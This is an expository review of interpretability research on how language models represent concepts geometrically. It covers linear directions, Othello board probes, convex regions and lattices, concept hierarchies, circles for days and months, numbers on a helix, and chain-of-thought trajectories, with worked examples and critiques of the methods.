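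The overlaps between related concepts are not much better evidence. The directions English⇒French and French⇒German overlapped, while English⇒French and German⇒Spanish were nearly orthogonal. But English⇒French and French⇒German both contain the average French word vector, so they would overlap even if each language's average vector were random. The test on held-out pairs is stronger evidence because random vectors would fail it. The choice of inner product also has some independent support. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured the relations between concepts when ordinary dot products did not.

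The method requires concepts with natural opposites. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without them, such as "about an animal".

### The Othello board

Whether a feature is linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. A good example comes from a small network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's discs. The network received only sequences of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) showed that non-linear probes could recover the position of the discs from the network's hidden states, while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly.

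In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell whether each square of an Othello board was empty, held a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or held a disc of the opponent ("yours"). These labels replaced empty, black and white.

| Probe | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|
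| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies with squares labelled "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

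The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two features. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × p is +1. A non-linear probe can multiply m and p, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum equals their product. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour even if the network represents both features perfectly as directions.

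The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because researchers can redefine a feature after a failed test. Here, though, the new definition led to a further prediction that could have failed. If the network uses these directions, adding the "mine" direction for a square should make it predict moves that are legal on the board with that square changed to "mine". Nanda and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions by adding the vector at every layer. They found an average of 0.10 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.72 without the added vector and 0.12 with the original study's more complicated non-linear method.

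Linear probes also help trace where the information in a hidden state comes from. A hidden state is a sum of updates, so its score on a linear probe is the sum of the updates' scores. When a player fills a square, attention in the first layer adds a vector roughly opposite to that square's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86.

The board directions don't explain everything the network does. In the second half of the game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network probably has a second way of finding them. The network is also a much simpler case than a language model, because it has only 60 tokens and its game has exact rules.

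Nanda and colleagues also suggest a deeper difficulty, which is that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a neuron's activation in a physics model equaled the squared distance between two objects, it would represent distance non-linearly but would linearly represent squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

### Facts that are linear only when they are common

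Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some relations are linear and others aren't. They studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be a middle-layer hidden state at "Miles Davis" and o the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The relation is linear if one matrix W and one vector b give

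o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly all musicians. This is more flexible than the parallelogram, which allows only the addition of b. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, using the average effect of small changes in s on o.

The main measure, called causality, is how often an edit based on W changes the model's answer as intended. The edit alters the hidden state for one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, for instance "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Across 24 relations and several stages of training, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text. Its correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower.

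Average causality also seemed to have a threshold, exceeding 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

A model can answer questions about a rare relation correctly without representing the relation as a consistent linear map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, but its causality score for the relation was only 44%. These stars and constellations had occurred together in the training data about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model recalls such facts.

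The evidence is correlational, since no one trained a model on text with altered frequencies. Common facts are also easier to learn, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with frequency. Still, this is one of the few results that can be used to predict which features will be linear. The result may also apply to reasoning across distant fields. Ideas from distant fields rarely occur together, so if the pattern extends beyond simple facts, the relations between them are less likely to have a consistent linear form.

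### One model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

The Othello and constellation results both suggest that asking whether the hypothesis is true is too vague. Lee and colleagues argue that the question has an answer only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They also separate two claims that researchers often confuse.

The first claim is that the model linearly represents a feature, meaning that some matrix W and vector b predict the feature from the hidden states in question with an average error below a stated tolerance. Probes test this. The second claim, which only interventions can test, is that the model uses the representation, meaning that changing it in a specified way changes the model's output as expected for that feature.

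This makes each claim refutable but less general. A result for gender in Llama-2 may not hold for gender in a newer model, or for sentiment in Llama-2. The survey lists several dozen papers that use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it in their own setting. Lee and colleagues accept these papers' findings as observations but point out that a non-linear method might have found more.

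Their definition of formation is also weaker than the original idea. The earlier example with two opposite steps would satisfy it, because the first coordinate predicts the class perfectly even though no shared direction exists. Steering with a direction therefore requires a separate test that one exists.

### Which changes of coordinates a claim survives

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a more mathematical objection in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A displacement, such as a steering vector, behaves differently from the weights of a probe under a change of coordinates, even though software stores both as lists of numbers.

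Suppose we triple the second coordinate of every hidden state. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). A probe with weights (1, 1), which adds the two coordinates, must become (1, ⅓) to give the same scores. The cosine between displacement and probe falls from 1 to 0.6, although the scores are unchanged and each displacement still connects the same hidden states. In general, transforming the hidden states by an invertible matrix A multiplies displacements by A and probes by the inverse transpose of A.

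Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn probes into displacements consistently under all such changes of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. The conversion also needs an inner product, and at the last layer the causal inner product can be used. When the coordinates change, the covariance of the unembedding vectors changes with them, so the formula still gives the correct steering vector. Ordinary cosine similarity can change with the coordinates.

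They therefore ask researchers to state which changes of coordinates their claim should survive. The more changes are allowed, the fewer properties remain.

| Allowed changes | Properties that remain |
|---|---|
| Any reversible linear change, plus a shift | Whether points lie on one line; the dimension of a subspace; whether subspaces intersect |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling and a shift | Also angles between directions, and nearest neighbours |
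| Rotation, reflection and a shift | Also distances, and the length of a steering vector |

The choice isn't entirely free, because the architecture allows some changes to a model's vectors that leave its output the same. Attention computes its weights from dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In a standard attention layer, one can stretch the keys along one direction and shrink the queries along it to compensate. This changes the cosines between keys but not the model's output, so what the model computes doesn't determine those cosines. The adjustment also leaves the hidden states in the residual stream unchanged, so the objection applies much less to most work on concept directions.

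An obvious reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model we have. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs before generalizing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that provides another defence. Under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none, so these properties would not depend on an accident of training. However, two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies in practice.

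### What steering achieves and where it fails

The best argument for directions is that they are useful. To steer a model, researchers commonly average its hidden states over texts with some trait, subtract the average over texts without it, and add a multiple of the resulting vector v while the model runs:

new h = h + αv

Lee and colleagues list examples of successful control over sentiment, political perspective, refusal and several other traits. In the most famous case, researchers increased the activity of a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's output began to focus on the bridge. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) concludes from such work that many high-level concepts are approximately linear, and that this is enough for practical control even if some are not.

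A plausible reason that models represent concepts as directions is that every layer begins by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, and a matrix can easily pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Some directions also generalise well. *Beyond the Black Box* cites work in which one linear probe separated true statements from false ones across different topics and datasets.

The length of the added vector often causes trouble. Yao and colleagues compare two well-known methods. One gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length but doesn't adjust for the layer, even though hidden states grow longer in later layers. The other keeps whatever length the examples produce. The same coefficient α can therefore mean a strong push in one study and a weak one in another.

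Intervening at only one layer may also have too little effect. In the Othello network, the predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues intervened at enough layers. They suggest that later layers still have access to the original information or partly undo the change.

Using a probe to choose the vector has its own risk, because the probe can also pick up concepts that tend to accompany the one it was trained on. Park and colleagues give the example of a gender probe whose French training texts are mostly about men. The probe could learn to use French as a clue to gender, and adding its weights to a hidden state might then change the language as well as the gender.

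## Concepts as regions, hierarchies and curves

A single direction suits a shift between two opposites, such as singular and plural. It seems less suited to "bird", which covers thousands of species, falls under "animal" and has no natural opposite, or to the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. Researchers have proposed representing categories like "bird" as regions and hierarchies of regions, and ordered values like the days as curves.

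### Convex regions

Gärdenfors claimed that natural concepts are convex regions. Natural concepts are roughly those that many languages have a word for and that children learn without much instruction. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it:

if x and y are in the region, then so is tx + (1 − t)y for every t between 0 and 1

On a temperature scale, "warm" might cover the range from 20 to 30 degrees, which is a convex region. "Not warm" includes 10 and 40 degrees but not 25, the point halfway between them, so it isn't convex.

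According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors based the claim that concepts are convex regions on experiments about how people divide up colours and on how easy convex regions are to learn. If a child remembers one typical example of each concept and assigns every new thing to the nearest example, the resulting regions are convex. One region can also lie inside another, as sky blue lies inside blue in an example from *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021).

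Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether neural networks have such regions. For text, they used RoBERTa-base and about 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. They took pairs of posts that the model assigned to the same topic and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their hidden states at a given layer. They fed these points through the remaining layers and counted how many the model still assigned to that topic. Another version of the test allows for curved arrangements by replacing the straight line with the shortest path through neighbouring data points.

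At the last layer, the regions are convex regardless of what the model has learned. The model assigns a hidden state h to the topic with the highest score w · h + b. Along a straight line, each score is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so a topic that scores highest at both ends also scores highest everywhere in between. Therefore, only the earlier layers can provide evidence for Gärdenfors's claim.

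Tětková and colleagues found approximate convexity throughout the networks, for text, images, sound and medical data. With 20 topics, random labels would give a path-based score of about 0.05, and the measured scores were significantly higher. Training the networks further on the labels generally made the regions more convex.

The evidence that convexity helps learning is weaker. If convexity helps, the network should find it easier to recognise classes after the further training if their regions were more convex before it. The correlation was only 0.22 for the path-based score and 0.24 for the straight-line score, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the differences in how easily the network recognised each class. RoBERTa-base is also a small, old model, and newsgroup topics are hardly natural concepts in Gärdenfors's sense.

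Convexity has an advantage over distances and angles because it survives any reversible linear change of coordinates. Stretching an axis, for example, keeps straight lines straight, so a convex region stays convex. The path-based score lacks this advantage because stretching can change which points are neighbours. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a similar account for a vision model, with convex regions for visual concepts and typical examples as their prototypes.

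### A lattice of half-spaces

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds convex regions out of concept directions. An attribute such as "can fly" has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

The points that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is a set of attributes, and its region is the overlap of their half-spaces. The more attributes a concept requires, the smaller its region.

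Take the attributes "flies" and "lays eggs", each with its own axis and a threshold of 0. Put an eagle at (2, 1), a bat at (1, −2), a salmon at (−2, 2) and a dog at (−1, −1). The two attributes give four concepts:

| Required attributes | Region | Animals in it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole plane | Eagle, bat, salmon, dog |
| Flies | Right half | Eagle, bat |
| Lays eggs | Upper half | Eagle, salmon |
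| Flies and lays eggs | Upper right quarter | Eagle |

These concepts form a lattice when ordered by containment of their regions. Any two have a meet, the largest concept contained in both, and a join, the smallest concept that contains both. The meet of "flies" and "lays eggs" is the quarter with the eagle. Their join is the whole plane. The dog is in neither half, but the join includes it because the two concepts share no attribute that would exclude it.

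Xiong proves that attributes with directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. The proof uses only a table of which objects have which attributes, and even a randomly filled table produces a lattice, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. That evidence has to come from checking whether the lattice matches a real hierarchy.

Xiong tested this with WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that an eagle is a kind of bird. The tests covered animals, plants, food, events and cognition in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each object's vector was an average of its synonyms' last-layer hidden states. Xiong used GPT-4o to choose the attributes and label which objects had them, then fitted a direction and a threshold for each attribute to these labels.

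Xiong predicted whether A is a kind of B by calculating how strongly A has the attributes prominent in B. Unlike cosine similarity, this score depends on the order of the two concepts. For example, an eagle has the typical attributes of a bird, but a bird need not have those of an eagle.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across models and domains. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 100.

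| Task | Fitted directions | Baseline using average vectors | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects have an attribute | 69.7 to 83.2 | 50.1 to 68.4 | 45.0 to 50.1 |
| Which concept is a kind of which | 57.1 to 77.1 | 50.6 to 66.7 | 33.3 to 50.6 |

The fitted directions beat the average vectors in 14 of the 15 hierarchy tests. The exception was Mistral-7B on plants, where the fitted directions scored 57.1 and the average vectors 60.5. Attributes of animals, plants and food were easier to predict than those of events and cognition. Scaling Llama 3 from 3 to 70 billion parameters narrowed this gap because it helped much more in the abstract domains.

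The half-space results are good, although they partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, which supplied the attributes. The results for meets and joins are harder to interpret. The join of "dog" and "wolf" sensibly gave "predator", "animal" and "canine", but the meet of "horse" and "zebra" gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion", even though a pony is not a zebra.

The printed formula for graded meets also seems to be reversed. It takes the smaller of the two concepts' scores on each attribute, but a meet must have every attribute of both concepts. For the bat and the salmon above, the formula gives (−2, −2), which describes an animal that neither flies nor lays eggs, such as the dog. Taking the larger scores gives (1, 2), which fits the eagle.

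### One region per token

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines regions without attributes. It defines the concept "dog" as the set of all final hidden states at which "dog" is the most likely next token. It calls this set a cell, and a category such as "pet" is the union of the cells for "dog", "cat" and so on.

The name comes from a type of diagram that gives each cell a centre c and a weight ν. A point z belongs to the cell with the smallest value of ‖z − c‖² − ν. If a token has the row w in the unembedding matrix and a constant b added to its score, Ma and Wolfinger set c = w/2 and ν = b + ‖w‖²/4. Then

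‖z − c‖² − ν = ‖z‖² − (w · z + b)

Since ‖z‖² is the same for every token, the smallest value on the left belongs to the token with the highest score. Each cell is convex for the same reason that the topic regions at RoBERTa's last layer are. A union of cells often isn't convex, so a category in this account can violate Gärdenfors's condition, whereas Xiong's categories never do.

The diagram restates the model's final scoring step, so it exists even in an untrained model. The centres and weights of a trained model could still be informative if they reflect a hierarchy. Ma and Wolfinger use a "domination score" to predict that "animal" is above "dog". The score is the weight of "animal" minus the weight of "dog" minus the squared distance between their centres. Their method was more accurate than Xiong's in seven of eight tests on two models, reaching 92% for animals in the small model Pythia-70M.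 In the eighth test, on cognition in the same model, it scored 45%, below its random baseline of 54%. Xiong's method scored only 34% to 56% in these tests, much worse than Xiong's own results would suggest, so the comparison may depend heavily on the set-up.

It is also unclear what the score measures. Ma and Wolfinger interpret a positive score as one cell containing the other, but the cells in such a diagram never overlap. A positive score means only that the centre of the "dog" cell lies on the "animal" side of the boundary between the two. When the constants b are zero, as in most current models, the score simplifies to

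½ (w_animal · w_dog − ‖w_dog‖²)

It therefore depends on the length of the vector for "dog", and vector length can vary with word frequency. A test on words of similar frequency would show how much of the result comes from the hierarchy. Ma and Wolfinger say they have not yet tried to steer a model with their geometry.

### Parents and children at right angles

Park and colleagues took a different approach to hierarchies in their 2025 extension of the linear representation hypothesis. Instead of a direction between two opposites, they give a concept such as "is an animal" a vector with a definite length. They then prove that the parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child and the parent:

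animal · (bird − animal) = 0

For example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "fish" (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". The vectors for "bird" and "animal" are not at right angles to each other, since their dot product is 4. The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a component that distinguishes birds from other animals, such as fish.

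The condition reflects the idea that steering from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the text is about, but not whether it is about an animal. In the example, this step is (0, −1, 1), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

The theory also represents a whole category as a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are the vectors for the category's members, such as "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish". In the simplest case, the polytope is a simplex, which has the fewest corners possible for its dimension, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 and report that the results agree with the theory. As in their earlier work, they measured angles after whitening the unembedding vectors.

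### Random categories produce the same shapes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not show this pattern. In one test, five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects, also formed simplices, and their vectors showed the same right angles. The vectors for real animal categories still showed these right angles when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers.

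Whitening explains much of this, because it makes the token vectors closer to orthogonal. If the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all of them exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test.

To see why, suppose a vocabulary has six words whose vectors are at right angles and have length 1. Put "piano", "Thursday" and "gravel" into a made-up category called "blegg", and represent the category by the average of its members:

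- blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- piano = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- piano − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of "blegg" and this difference is ⅓ × (⅔ − ⅓ − ⅓) = 0, as the theory predicts for a real parent and child. The same calculation works for any set of words inside any larger set. The three words also form an equilateral triangle with sides of length √2, although they have nothing in common.

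Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, so the pattern still holds approximately. Polytopes are similarly easy to find in this space. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and a random fifth point almost never falls inside it.

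Golechha and colleagues also tested emotion words and found that "joy" and "sadness" were close to orthogonal. They see this as a further problem because they expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This argument is less convincing than the one from nonsense categories, since "joy" and "sadness", like "hot" and "cold", occur in similar contexts and there is no strong reason to expect their vectors to be opposite. The nonsense categories still show that right angles and simplices alone are not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

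### What survives the critique

Hierarchies produce another geometric pattern that random categories don't. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the fact that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to occur together in text. They show that word vectors learned from such text should separate broad categories along the directions of greatest variance and finer ones along directions with less variance.

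A small example with "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" shows how this works. Let a word's co-occurrence score be 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its category (plants or animals) and 0.2 with the words in the other category. The principal directions of the word vectors are the eigenvectors of this table of scores, and the eigenvalues give the variance along them:

| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
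|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flower from tree | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Bird from fish | 0.5 |

If the score is a within a category and b between categories, the broad split has the eigenvalue 1 + a − 2b and the finer splits have 1 − a. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue whenever a > b, which means that words in the same category occur together more often than words in different categories. If all the words were orthogonal, a and b would both be 0 and every pattern, broad or fine, would have the eigenvalue 1.

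Nava and Wyart proved the corresponding result for trees in which every branch divides in two. They then tested it on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each word at the top. The leading directions in the word vectors matched the predicted ones substantially better than with shuffled words, both in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. In Gemma, this held with and without whitening, so whitening can't be the cause.

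They also repeated Park and colleagues' test of right angles. For true parents, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child was close to 0, while for shuffled parents it was clearly different. This comparison doesn't answer the critique, because it only shows whether one set of words contains another, not whether either set means anything. "Blegg" would pass it too. In the six-word example, the cosine is 0 for "piano" and its parent "blegg", but −0.5 for "piano" and the category made up of the other three words.

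The order of the splits is therefore the better evidence that the vectors contain a real hierarchy. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy comes from word statistics rather than a special mechanism for handling categories. Their theory explains how the pattern can arise in word2vec, but they have no theory of how training a transformer would produce it, so the agreement with Gemma is only an observation. A pattern that comes from word statistics could still be useful to the model.

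Both studies also examine only the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per token regardless of context. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. Nava and Wyart cite it as evidence that a linear map can predict a general concept's hidden state from that of a more specific concept.

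### Days and months on circles

Word statistics can produce curves as well as trees. Nava and Wyart describe related work that explains why the months form a circle. If two months occur together less often the further apart they are in the yearly cycle, where December is next to January, the two strongest patterns that distinguish the months are the cosine and sine of their position in the cycle. These patterns have the same variance, so plotting one against the other gives a circle.

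In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the days of the week and the months form circles in the hidden states of language models. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it can't be broken down into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. A person's height and year of birth, for example, may take up two dimensions, but they are two separate features. The coordinates of a point on a circle can't be separated this way because each limits the other, so if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0.

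Days of the week arranged on a circle are a counterexample to the claim that every concept is a single direction. If Monday is at 0° and each following day is 51.4° further around, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). The cosine between these steps is −0.90, so adding the vector that moves Monday to Tuesday would move Thursday almost directly away from Friday. No single direction can put the days in order either. On the horizontal axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate.

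Much about the circle is still linear. It lies in a flat plane, and two linear probes can read off its coordinates. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe can also detect Friday. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by 103°, which the same matrix performs for every day of the week. The circle therefore satisfies Lee and colleagues' broader definition of a linear representation, as long as the feature is the pair of coordinates and not the number of the day.

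Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the position on the circle during processing, the answers changed accordingly. This is better evidence that the models use the circles than the shape alone, since the shape could simply reflect which words occur together in the training text.

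### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties, such as the last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a line with several circles. The representation of a number n is roughly a linear combination of n itself and the coordinates

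cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line gives the approximate size of the number. The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36°. For 27 + 35, the 7 is at 252° and the 5 is at 180°, which add up to 432°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 72°, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 62.

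A linear map can add a fixed number of units, but adding two numbers that can both vary requires something more:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

A weighted sum can't produce the products of coordinates on the right-hand side, just as it couldn't produce the colour of a disc in the Othello network. The calculation is therefore nonlinear, even though the coordinates of the helix can be linear. Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on the helix and found strong evidence that the models use it for addition and subtraction.

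### Distance along the curve

Two points on a curve can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) developed a theory of such shapes, which they call representation manifolds, in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They consider features with a distance defined between their values, such as colours or dates, and assume that the cosine between two representations depends on the distance between the corresponding values. Under suitable conditions, the shortest path along the manifold then reflects the distance between the values, even where the straight-line distance does not.

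On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by a small angle θ (in radians) are 2 sin(θ/2) apart in a straight line, which is almost exactly θ, their distance along the circle. Opposite points are only 2 apart in a straight line, but 3.14 apart along the circle. If we divide the half-circle into 100 small steps and add up their straight-line lengths, we get 3.14 again. So straight-line distances can be reliable between nearby points even when they are misleading between distant ones, and adding up a chain of short distances can recover the distance along the curve.

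Steering a model halfway from Monday to Thursday in a straight line leads to a point only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, whereas every day is 1 from the centre. No day of the week produces a state like that, so the model's behaviour there may be hard to predict. Moving along the circle instead would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The path-based test of convexity also follows the data, because a set of points on a curve can have no gaps along the curve and still fail the straight-line test.

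### Tracking the length of a line

The most detailed study of a curve in a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains and how long the lines are, and determine whether the next word will fit.

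The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far on a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Learned dictionary features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, are each active for a range of counts, and these ranges overlap along the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, the brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular location. If the vectors can't be too long, a winding curve can fit a hundred counts with more space between neighbours than a straight line can.

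The model then compares the current count with the line width, which it also represents on a curve. Certain attention heads, units within the attention step, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match best when the count is just below the width. The model uses this match to detect that the end of the line is near. In later layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions. This lets a linear boundary separate cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't, such as an 8-character word when 6 characters remain.

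Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the model. Changing its representation of the character count changed its predictions of line breaks. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count when inserted into the text, and compared these sequences to visual illusions.

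## A chain of reasoning as a path

Joining the hidden states of a chain of thought in order gives a path, also called a trajectory. The path shows the order in which a model passes through these states, whereas the circle of weekdays and the curve of character counts show only where hidden states can lie. Researchers have examined whether the shape of such paths reveals the logic of an argument, the difficulty of a problem or signs that an answer will be wrong.

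### Paths over layers, tokens and steps

The word "trajectory" can refer to several different sequences of points, even within one run of one model:

- **Layers:** the path stays at one token and follows its vector up through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 33 points (the input vector and one per layer), however long the text is.
- **Tokens:** the path stays at one layer and moves along the text, so a chain of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 points.
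- **Reasoning steps:** the path has one vector per step, often a pooled one, and in the studies below it usually has between 4 and 16 points.

A finding about one kind of path may not hold for another. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words with different likely continuations, so a path over tokens jumps around a lot. Averaging the tokens in each step smooths out many of these jumps.

### Displacement, directness and curvature

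Take a path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its displacement is the last point minus the first, (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41. The path itself has a length of 2, because each of its two moves has a length of 1. Directness compares the two:

directness = length of the displacement / length of the path

Here the directness is 1.41 / 2 = 0.71. Directness is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that returns to its starting point.

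The difference between two successive points is called the velocity. In the example the velocities are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the path makes a right-angled turn. Menger curvature measures how sharp such a turn is. Three points that aren't on one line lie on exactly one circle, and the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of that circle:

curvature = 4 × area of the triangle / product of its three sides

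The triangle has an area of 0.5 and sides of 1, 1 and 1.41, so the curvature is 2 / 1.41 = 1.41. The curvature of a straight line is 0.

Curvature depends on the size of the moves as well as the angle between them. Doubling all the coordinates halves the curvature but leaves the directness unchanged. An equivalent formula for curvature is 2 sin θ divided by the distance between the first and third points, where θ is the angle between the two moves. If the turns in a path have similar angles, its curvature mostly reflects the distance between points two moves apart.

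### Thirty arguments on twenty topics

*The Geometry of Reasoning* tests whether the path of an argument depends more on its logic than on its subject. The researchers had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps and express each one on 20 topics, in four languages per topic (English, Chinese, German and Japanese), which gives 2,400 texts. The dataset contains 2,430, so the other 30 are presumably the skeletons written in symbols.

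In one skeleton, A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, so B follows and then C. In the weather version, moisture converges over a city, so thunderclouds develop, so heavy rain falls. In the finance version, a firm earns enough to cover its interest payments, so it is considered able to pay, so the bank approves a loan.

The researchers fed the finished texts to several models and averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each step. They then compared texts that had the same logic, the same topic or the same language. They used cosine similarity for positions and velocities, and correlation for the sequence of curvatures. The results for Qwen3 0.6B were:

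| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Positions therefore depend most on language, while velocity and curvature depend most on logic. Results were similar in five other models with up to 8 billion parameters, where texts with the same logic had velocity similarities of 0.15 to 0.19. The researchers conclude that reasoning is a smooth flow and that logic controls its velocity. They prefer this picture to reasoning graphs, which connect clusters of states. They also see the result as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that language models recombine text without understanding it.

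### Logic or sentence type?

Subtracting one step from the next removes anything that stays constant throughout a text, including most of the effect of its topic and language. Suppose each step's vector is the sum of a part for the topic and a part for the type of sentence. Let the topic part be (10, 0) for weather and (0, 10) for finance, and let the sentence part be (1, 0) for a conditional and (0, 1) for a conclusion. A conditional followed by a conclusion then gives these paths:

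- Weather: (11, 0), then (10, 1)
- Finance: (1, 10), then (0, 11)

The positions at each step have a cosine of only 0.10, but both velocities are (−1, 1), so their cosine is 1. The topic and language scores therefore fall from position to velocity by about as much as subtraction alone would lower them. The more informative result is that texts with the same logic still have similar velocities.

But those texts also contain the same types of sentence in the same order. In the published example, the conditional steps begin with "If" in English and "Wenn" in German. The conclusions refer back to earlier steps with phrases such as "From [1] and [5]", with the same numbers on every topic and in every language. If a model recognised only these connectives and references, its embeddings would still move in similar ways through texts with the same skeleton.

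Shuffling the steps can't show whether the model follows the logic or only the sentence types. If each text has its own random order, the third step may be a conclusion in one text and a conditional in another, so similarity disappears in either case. The researchers ran this test only on Qwen3 0.6B. A better control, which the study doesn't report, would keep the connectives and reference numbers but change the statements so that the conclusions no longer follow. If the velocities remained just as similar, logic couldn't be the cause.

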